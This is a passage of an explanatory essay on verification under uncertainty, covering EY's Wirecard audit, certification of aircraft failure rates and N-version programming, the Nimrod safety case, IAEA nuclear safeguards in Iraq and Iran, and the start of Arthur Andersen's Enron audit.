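Auditors find it hard to refuse an opinion because the consequences can be severe. Lenders may withdraw when they see a refusal, known as a disclaimer, and a company that was merely disorganised may then fail. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept accounts that the auditor has qualified for lack of evidence, so auditors of listed American companies have few options between giving a clean opinion and causing a crisis. An auditor with doubts therefore has a strong incentive to keep asking for documents until one of them justifies signing.

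### Wirecard's €1.9 billion

Wirecard processed card payments for online merchants. It said that in countries where it had no licence, it worked through partner firms, which supposedly generated much of its profit. It also said that the earnings were in Asian bank accounts in a trustee's name. By the end of 2019 these accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's total assets.

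EY had audited Wirecard since 2009 and gave clean opinions on its accounts for 2014 to 2018, though it had reasons for doubt during that time. *Urteil III ZR 438/23* (2025), a judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, recounts that Wirecard hired EY in 2016 to investigate allegations about the price it had paid for three Indian companies. Wirecard's management board pushed to end the investigation, which stopped in 2018. On 16 March 2017, EY told Wirecard that the company had not adequately proved some of its revenue for 2015 and 2016, and that this could lead to a qualified opinion. EY repeated the warning on 29 March but gave a clean opinion on 5 April.

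The cash should have been easier to check than the revenue. But the Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for several years EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of it to confirm the balance, relying instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. The trustee was a third party, but its letter proved only that the trustee said the money was there. If the bank had refused to discuss an account in someone else's name, EY could have asked the trustee to authorise a reply, and a refusal would itself have been a warning.

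In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal documents that suggested Wirecard had invented some of its business. The supervisory board hired another audit firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed, because it had not received the evidence it needed. It also could not verify about €1 billion of the trustee money. Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found nothing that required a correction to the accounts, which was misleading because the report's main finding was that the evidence was missing.

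Wirecard had meanwhile changed its trustee, and the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. When EY checked with the banks in June 2020, they said the account documents were false. EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 financial statements, talks about a credit line failed, and the company filed for insolvency on 25 June.

EY described the affair as an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and said that even very robust audit procedures may not uncover such collusion. That is true in general, but asking a bank for a balance is an ordinary procedure, and the fraud collapsed within days once the banks replied. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties. It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients, and fined five individual auditors.

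### The courts, six years later

The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants began in December 2022. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). *Wirecard-Skandal* (Knauth, 2026) reports that the dispute at the trial is about who committed the fraud, and that nobody disputes that it took place and was worth billions.

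Investors have mostly sought compensation from EY because it can still pay. About 50,000 shareholders claimed some €8.5 billion from Wirecard's insolvent estate, which holds about €650 million. The Federal Court ruled in November 2025 that they do not rank as ordinary creditors (Fiedler 2025, *BGH*), so they can expect little from the estate.

The investors' case against EY has gone slowly, partly because of a disagreement about whom an audit opinion addresses. Germany lets investors bundle claims about false market information into a single model case. In BayObLG's *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025), Bavaria's highest court held that the opinion is not the auditor's own statement to the market under that law, because Wirecard published it and EY had not taken on the job of informing investors. The Federal Court upheld the decision in October 2026. The ruling does not clear EY, and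 investors can still sue it individually for breaching its audit duties. Their lawyers welcomed the decision because they want to restart lawsuits that had been on hold, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). In another decision, the Federal Court allowed a bank that had lent to Wirecard to proceed separately, according to a summary by the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026).

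EY probably failed to see that the cash was missing because it did not ask the bank. Asking posed no technical difficulty, but EY may have misjudged what a trustee's letter could prove. There is no public evidence that it knew the money was missing.

EY had identified the gap in the evidence for Wirecard's revenue and told the company about it in writing, so ignorance cannot explain the clean opinion of April 2017. Either convincing evidence arrived in the week after EY's second warning, or EY accepted weaker evidence. A German parliamentary inquiry examined documents from the audit, could not understand how EY had justified a clean opinion, and concluded that there had been "serious failures".

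More of the evidence may now become available. In December 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof ruled that Wirecard's insolvency administrator may inspect EY's files on the 2016 to 2019 audits and the Indian investigation, and that EY must answer his questions about the 2016 audit. The court rejected his claim to the files for 2014 and 2015 and refused to order EY to preserve its files.

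## How can anyone certify a failure rate too low to test?

EY could have exposed Wirecard's missing cash by asking a bank, but no outside party can confirm the claims that aviation authorities certify, because those claims concern failures that have not happened yet. American and European rules require any failure that would destroy a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one per billion flight hours.

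European regulators explain the number in their guidance, AMC 25.1309. Airliners had had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system faults per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance among them.

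### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a manufacturer wants to prove by testing alone that a system meets this target. If failures happen at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rate × T). For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system failing once per billion hours would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

T = ln(1/0.05) × 1 billion = 3.0 × 1 billion = 3 billion hours.

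Under the rule of three, statisticians can be 95% confident after n hours without a failure that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. The auditor's sample of 60 dollars came from the same factor of 3.0. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, one aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340,000 years without a failure, and a thousand aircraft would need about 340 years. If the engineers change the design in the meantime, they may have to start the test again.

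Testers could try to save time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. In the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli applied this idea to data from six experimental programs, with a target of one failure per ten billion hours. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

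Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. If testers start with no opinion about a program and it runs for 10,000 hours without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of lasting another 10,000. To claim much more, they need good reasons beyond the test to trust the program. Evidence of good engineering practice helps, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think any combination of the available evidence could justify a claim of one failure per billion hours.

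### Multiplying small numbers

Engineers therefore break the problem into parts that they can test. In a fault tree, they start with a catastrophe, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and work backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems and needs only one, and each fails once per 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

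1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion.

Testers can measure a failure rate of one in 100,000. Multiplying the rates of two such systems gives the chance that both fail, but only if they fail independently. The auditor's risk model had the same weakness. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical faults in components with separate casings and power supplies. Even then, something outside the aircraft can disable every component at once. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over Indonesia and all four engines stopped, though the crew restarted them and landed. In *When Failure is an Option* (2009), the sociologist John Downer argues that ambiguities in how regulators reason about redundancy make their predictions imperfect.

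A rare shared cause can make the calculated failure rate far too low. If something disables both hydraulic systems once per 10 million hours, the true rate is about a thousand times the calculated one. Testers would have only about an 8% chance of seeing the double failure in 100 years of continuous operation, and might conclude from its absence that the systems were independent.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

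Redundancy is harder to achieve with software, because two copies of a program contain the same bugs. In the 1970s researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the computer uses the majority output. If the teams make unrelated mistakes, engineers can multiply the failure rates again.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their answers with those of a well-tested reference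 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave a wrong answer in less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of those cases.

Some pairs did much worse than that tenfold average. In a million cases, a program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California failed 936 times. If those failures were independent, both programs would be expected to fail on the same case about 0.3 times. Instead, the California program failed all 323 times the Virginia program did, so adding it as a backup would have prevented none of those failures.

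About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Several students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused the shared faults. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people tend to make mistakes on the same parts.

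Students writing small programs may not represent industry. Knight and Leveson noted that their most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes, but they accepted that the result might not extend to other applications. Butler and Finelli pointed out a more general limit. Such experiments can disprove independence in programs that fail fairly often, but they can never confirm it at one failure per billion hours, because nobody would see enough joint failures to count.

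*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents from several companies in three programming languages. The programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, and changing the company or the language did not prevent it.

Majority voting among three of these programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. About 68% of the possible trios never failed, but nearly all the others failed about 419 times, roughly as often as a typical faulty program on its own. Separate versions are therefore worth having, but engineers can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they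 will fail together.

### Certifying the way software was written

Aviation authorities look at how carefully the developer worked and do not ask for a measured failure rate for software errors. They usually judge the work against DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. Its drafters gave no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes their explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

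The strictest level, Level A, applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the person who did the work must check it. Developers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and account for any code that they can't trace to a requirement.

Level A also requires demanding tests, called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels, the wheels are turning and the pilot has pulled the lever. Testers must show that each condition can change the software's decision by itself. They need one test with all three conditions true and three more, each with a different condition false.

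Such tests can reveal that a programmer left out a condition, but not that the requirement was wrong. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw, and two people died. The aircraft had been slow to start braking, partly because its software, as its designers had specified, delayed braking until there were signs that both main wheels were firmly on the ground.

The approach assumes that careful work produces software reliable enough to meet the target, but nobody has measured how much a given level of care lowers the failure rate. Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* that a British regulator admitted the authorities could not fully verify the A320's software.

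### Learning from earlier aircraft

Certifiers can estimate failure rates better when a new system resembles an old one. If a pump design has run for 50 million hours on earlier aircraft, certifiers can use its measured failure rate, provided the pump will operate under the same conditions on the new aircraft. Assuming that the conditions match can be a serious mistake. Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996 because its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, which flew a different path.

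Crashes are too rare for engineers to learn much from them, so airlines and regulators also collect reports of smaller incidents. Suppose crews report ten fuel leaks per million flight hours, and engineers think one leak in 10,000 would start a fire. Multiplying the two gives one fire per billion hours. Leaks are common enough to count, as long as crews report them, but the engineers' figure of one fire per 10,000 leaks may be little more than a guess. Incident reports are probably more useful as warnings than for estimating failure rates, provided someone acts on them.

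### Do regulators judge the aircraft or the engineers?

Downer thinks that regulators' calculations hide how they reach their decisions. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), he argues that the FAA assesses the people who build aeroplanes rather than the aeroplanes. He quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who wrote that assessors look at "how hard we tried" because nobody can measure "how well we've done".

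One of Downer's examples is the test in which engineers fire dead birds into a running engine. The FAA set the speed at 200 knots. The pilots' union objected that airliners often hit birds at higher speeds, and the FAA replied that 200 knots puts more stress on the fan blade because the blade cuts off a heavier slice of bird. The union doubted that too. Settling such disputes requires detailed knowledge of the particular engine, which the manufacturer's engineers have and FAA staff often lack. The FAA therefore relies on the manufacturer's employees for much of the certification work (the 737 MAX is the best-known case) and tries to find out which of them are competent and honest. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation.

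Some of his evidence is weaker than his argument. He notes that 43% of 90 FAA certification engineers had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification, while many had received management training. This is consistent with his thesis, but it could also mean that the agency simply neglected technical training. He does show convincingly that FAA staff could not check most of the engineering themselves.

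Judging people runs into a problem similar to the one Knight and Leveson found, because honest and able engineers can share a blind spot. Downer's example is smoke hoods and rear-facing seats, which might help passengers survive a crash. Regulators struggle to make the case for them because the industry thinks of a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash.

Regulators can reply that their method works. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for decades, so their service records eventually test the predictions, and most modern types have passed. Downer (2017) accepts this in *The Aviation Paradox*, citing a 1998 calculation that a traveller would have to take a random flight every day for 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash.

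But Downer credits service history. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and study every accident, so regulators are mostly predicting that the next airliner will be about as reliable as the last one. Even fly-by-wire controls spent decades in military aircraft before airliners used them. Concorde was a much bigger departure. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a rate Downer considers at least ten times worse than that of conventional airliners. One crash is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but Concorde's record doesn't support the idea that regulators can predict the reliability of a radically new aircraft.

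Downer's explanation seems right, but even a well-known design doesn't guarantee safety. The 737 MAX was a new version of one of the most heavily used airliners in history, and two crashed within two years of its entry into service. We also can't tell from the good overall record which of the methods produced it, because manufacturers use all of them on every new type.

### The safety case

Engineers still have to combine this evidence into one judgement. In many British industries they do so in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Some AI developers now write them too.

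A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this aircraft is acceptably safe to fly", and divides it into smaller ones, often one for each hazard. For the claim that fire in a certain compartment is unlikely enough, the argument might be that fuel cannot reach it, that nothing inside is hot enough to ignite fuel, and that the crew could put out a fire. Each statement needs evidence, such as a test or an inspection.

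A reader can then see which evidence supports which claim, and reject a weak step without redoing all the work. But the authors know from the start what they are supposed to conclude, so they may collect evidence that the system is safe instead of looking for ways it is dangerous.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection.

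The Nimrod had a safety case. Britain had made them mandatory for military aircraft in 2002, when the Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, and they treated the case as paperwork.

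Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's summary of what went wrong. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of them was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team later classed H73 as tolerable. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

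QinetiQ's job was to catch such problems. According to Haddon-Cave, it sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. It had the expertise to understand them, and it would have taken little expertise to notice that so many hazards were still marked "Open". If QinetiQ had read the documents it was approving, it could have discovered that BAE Systems had misled its customer.

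BAE Systems responded that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Even if that is true, it does not excuse leaving a known fire hazard unassessed. The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" and make them short, easy to understand and "home-grown" (Risktec, *The folly of ‘paper safety’*).

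## How do nuclear inspectors verify what a state declares?

Nuclear inspectors have a harder job than QinetiQ had with the Nimrod, because they must consider that a government may falsify its reports and hide whole buildings.

Nuclear inspectors get their authority from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. All but five of its members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires those states to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state signs its own safeguards agreement with the agency, nearly always based on a standard text from the early 1970s. The agreement requires the state to keep accounts of all its nuclear material, report them to the agency and let inspectors check them.

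The aim of IAEA safeguards, as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), is the "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use for weapons or for unknown purposes. The agency can warn of diversion but has no power to stop it.

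Inspectors normally aim to detect a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Cochran, who worked on nuclear issues at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, found the one-month target puzzling because the agency itself estimated that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days.

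### Balancing the books

Inspectors check a plant's accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Over a period, usually a year, they calculate

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg. It should have 600 kg, so the difference is 10 kg. Somebody may have stolen the missing plutonium, but an honest plant could easily have the same difference, because plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, leaves with the waste and slowly decays into other elements. All four numbers are also measurements with some error, so the difference is sometimes negative and the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

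The errors are a particular problem at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. The plutonium is inside intensely radioactive fuel rods when it arrives, so nobody can weigh it then. Until the plant has dissolved the fuel and taken samples, the operator has to rely on a calculation of how much plutonium the reactor produced.

Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what engineers designed Japan's Rokkasho plant to do, and the measurement uncertainty is 1%. The standard deviation of the difference is then 80 kg. Inspectors who accept a false alarm in 5% of years have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of exceeding that level despite the measurement errors, a real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

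(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg.

That is 33 times the significant quantity of 8 kg. If a thief took exactly 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were missing. To detect such a theft reliably from the accounts, inspectors would have to cut the standard deviation to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium that passes through the plant.

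More frequent accounting helps detect a sudden theft. If the plant balances its books every month, about 667 kg passes through between balances, and with the same 1% uncertainty the detectable loss falls to about 22 kg. But a thief who takes 700 g a month will still have more than 8 kg by the end of the year. If an instrument always reads slightly low, its errors accumulate instead of cancelling out.

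Cochran reported that the unexplained difference at reprocessing plants was about 0.5% to 1% of the fuel's plutonium. He concluded that a state with a large plant could take a significant quantity in about a month without the agency noticing. This criticism of the accounts is fair, but inspectors don't rely on accounts alone.

Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura shows how hard a real discrepancy can be to interpret. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that it could not account for about 206 kg of plutonium, roughly 3% of what the plant had handled since 1977. Three months later it cut the figure to 59 kg, explaining that most of the rest had gone into waste and some had decayed into americium. At a nearby fuel factory, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside the sealed cabinets where workers handled it, and the operator had to clean out the cabinets to measure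 it properly.

Nobody found evidence that Japan had diverted any of this plutonium, and the innocent explanations are plausible. But the remaining 59 kg was more than seven significant quantities. Most observers accepted the discrepancy as an accounting problem partly because they trusted Japan for other reasons. The same discrepancy in a country that had obstructed inspectors would have caused a crisis.

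### Seals and cameras

Inspectors try to make up for weak accounts by monitoring the material between measurements. After measuring a container, an inspector can close it with a wire and lock the wire's ends inside a small metal cap. Technicians have already photographed the unique scratches inside the cap. On a later visit, the inspector cuts off this seal and sends it to the agency, where technicians compare the scratches with the photograph. If they match and the wire is intact, nobody has opened that closure, and the earlier measurement is still valid.

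Cameras cover places that inspectors can't easily seal, such as the ponds where reactors store spent fuel. Radiation detectors at a plant's exits can reveal plutonium being taken out. The detectors may therefore expose the theft of 8 kg from a large reprocessing plant even if it doesn't show up in the accounts.

The agency calls an unbroken record of this sort continuity of knowledge. It depends on a good measurement at the start, because an intact seal doesn't show whether the material was genuine when it was sealed. It also depends on covering every way out, so inspectors examine the container as well as the seal in case someone has cut through the back.

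If a camera in a storeroom fails for a week, inspectors can count and measure the contents again. This is tedious, but if everything is there, the gap in monitoring has probably done no lasting harm. A gap at a working centrifuge factory is much worse. Inspectors who return after a year can count the centrifuges still there, but not the ones the factory made and sent elsewhere in the meantime. They then have to reconstruct production from the state's own records, which are what they wanted to check.

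### Iraq passed its inspections

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Most of its declared weapons-usable material was fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year and found it all present. They accounted for it again in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with huge electromagnets. Some worked at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not enter. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to open its nuclear programme to much more intrusive inspections. That June, inspectors chased a convoy of trucks as it left a military base. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the cargo, which turned out to be parts of the enrichment machines. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July.

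After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel. It planned to do this between inspections, but the war interrupted the work. Inspectors would have discovered the diversion at their next visit, by which time Iraq might have had several months to work on a bomb.

The inspectors' reports on the declared fuel had been right. The standard agreement covered all of a state's nuclear material and allowed the agency to ask for a special inspection outside the places the state had declared. But inspectors had concentrated on the declared places and had little information about where else to look.

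### Finding what is missing from the list

After Iraq, the agency emphasized the difference between correctness and completeness much more. A declaration is correct if the items on it are what the state claims, and complete if nothing relevant is missing. Recounting the declared items, however carefully, tests only correctness.

Inspectors can test whether a declaration is complete by analyzing samples in a laboratory. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but analysis of inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so at least three times. The dispute led North Korea to refuse to open two suspected waste sites in 1993.

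Inspectors have routinely taken environmental samples since the mid-1990s. They wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth, and laboratories measure the isotopes in particles too small to see. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who considered this a significant deterrent to secretly making highly enriched uranium in a plant that is supposed to make only low-enriched uranium. Particles nearly always escape, and cleaning up all of them is very difficult.

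Swipes are less useful for finding out how a particle got there. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran said the traces had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, and later tests on parts from Pakistan largely supported this explanation.

Miller also described how an operator could evade the swipes. After the inspectors' monthly visit, the operator could feed undeclared uranium through a declared plant to make extra low-enriched uranium, whose particles would look like those of the legitimate product. A hidden plant could then enrich it further. A plant that could make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year might cover only 500 square metres, about the size of two tennis courts. It would use little electricity and release almost nothing into the air, so inspectors would struggle to find it without a tip-off.

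The agency's main legal remedy is the Additional Protocol, whose standard text its board approved in 1997. States that accept it must also declare activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, generally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting, but they still can't search wherever they like. The protocol is also voluntary, although more than 140 states have brought it into force.

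Commercial satellite images can show inspectors a new building or a road to a tunnel in places they can't visit, but rarely what is inside.

### Judging the state as a whole

The agency combines all this information in what it calls the state-level concept. Its analysts ask how a particular state could acquire material for a bomb, instead of working through a fixed list of checks at each plant. A country with plenty of spent fuel but no reprocessing plant would have to build one secretly to get that material, so inspectors look for signs of such a plant as well as counting the fuel.

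By 2014 the IAEA had drawn up tailored plans for 53 states, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The plans took account of each state's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting system, how well it cooperated and the agency's past experience there.

Several governments objected, with Russia among the most vocal. They feared that the agency would make subjective judgements about which states to trust, perhaps using intelligence from those states' rivals, and would inspect some countries more harshly than others for political reasons. The IAEA replied that the approach gave it no new rights, that it would use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and that checking nuclear accounts would remain central to its work. It also held six technical meetings with member states in 2014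 to answer their questions.

This reply is only partly convincing. Two analysts can follow the same procedure and still disagree about how cooperative a government is. Each state's plan is an internal agency document, so outsiders can't easily check whether the agency treats similar countries alike. But an inspectorate that made no such judgements would be easier to fool, as Iraq showed, and would have to spend as much effort on a state with nothing to hide as on one that had already lied to it.

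### Iran since 2021

Inspectors in Iran have lost most of their tools, some well before the recent wars. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, during a dispute over the 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Since then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. The agency therefore can't estimate how many centrifuges Iran has. Until June 2025, inspectors could still measure uranium at the declared enrichment plants, so they knew far more about Iran's uranium than about the machines that could enrich it further in secret.

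Inspectors had also found uranium particles at several places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, and Iran had not credibly explained them. On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Reuters reported 19 votes for the resolution, three against and 11 abstentions. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

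The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which needs little further work to reach weapons grade. It had verified 432.9 kg of this and worked out the rest from information such as operating records. The significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the stock contained about ten significant quantities.

According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, but not to the bombed ones. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency could not tell what the vehicles were carrying and asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and all inspections stopped. They resumed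 in June, but only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible" and that Iran was not to blame for the loss of continuity, noting that the agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors. This is a reasonable defence of Iran's refusal to open bombed sites during a war, but a much weaker excuse for failing to send accounting reports, which don't require access to damaged sites. The agency had even offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran. The attacks also can't explain the loss of information about centrifuges, which began four years before them.

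The agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, shows little progress. The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency that it could not proceed with talks on inspections under the threat of American attack but would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it* (2026). In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

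Even with full access, inspectors might never account for all the uranium. If they recovered 400 kg of the 440.9 kg that was most highly enriched, the missing 40.9 kg would be about one significant quantity, and they would have to work out whether the bombing had scattered it or someone had taken it.

### How to say "we don't know"

The best conclusion a state can receive in the agency's annual statement is that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities. The agency reserves this for states where it has enough access, normally through the Additional Protocol, to look for undeclared material and has found no sign of any. For many other states, it concludes only that "declared nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities. The difference is easy to miss, but the weaker conclusion would not have covered any of Iraq's hidden programme.

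In June 2026 the IAEA could not give even the weaker assurance about most of Iran's declared material. It listed what it "cannot verify", including the size of the uranium stockpile and the number of centrifuges, and made an exception for Bushehr. It also gave the last known figures and identified the missing access and reports. This resembles an auditor's refusal to give an opinion, but the agency adds that the missing information is itself a proliferation concern.

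Najafi objected that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material in Iran, and that the board could not condemn a violation its own inspectors had not established. But the board's 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, the board can also act when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Without this rule, a state could avoid a finding by keeping inspectors out. The drawback is that the finding is the same whether the government has hidden its uranium or can't reach it under the rubble.

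The board made that finding in June 2025 but repeatedly put off reporting it to the UN Security Council, to give Iran time to cooperate. In a joint statement, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Western powers argued that this patience had achieved nothing. On 9 September 2026 the board voted to report Iran, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The council is unlikely to act because both can veto its resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

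## Why did Arthur Andersen approve Enron's accounts?

The IAEA could at least report what it was unable to verify in Iran. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest audit firms, had far better access to the American energy company Enron than the IAEA had to Iran, and had even helped design many of the transactions it audited. It still gave clean opinions on four years of accounts that overstated Enron's profits and understated its debts.

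Enron, which traded gas and electricity from Houston, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States. On 16 October 2001 it announced a $544 million loss on dealings with a partnership that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had set up and managed. It also cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. In November it corrected its accounts going back to 1997, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy.

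Most of the evidence about the auditors comes from two investigations. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, examined the partnerships for Enron's board. They saw only some of Andersen's working papers, and the firm did not let them interview the staff involved. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) drew on more than a million pages of subpoenaed documents. Enron's directors had an obvious reason to blame the auditors. The senators had less reason to and criticised the directors severely, but they also found that Andersen had gone along with accounting it privately doubted.

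### Three per cent from an outsider

A company that controls another business normally has to include that business's debts and losses in its own accounts, which accountants call consolidation. In the 1990s, an exception applied to special-purpose entities, companies or partnerships with one narrow job, such as owning a power plant. The sponsor could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled it, had invested at least 3% of the value of the entity's assets, and kept that money at risk throughout. An entity with $100 million of assets needed only $3 million from an outsider and could borrow the other $97 million.

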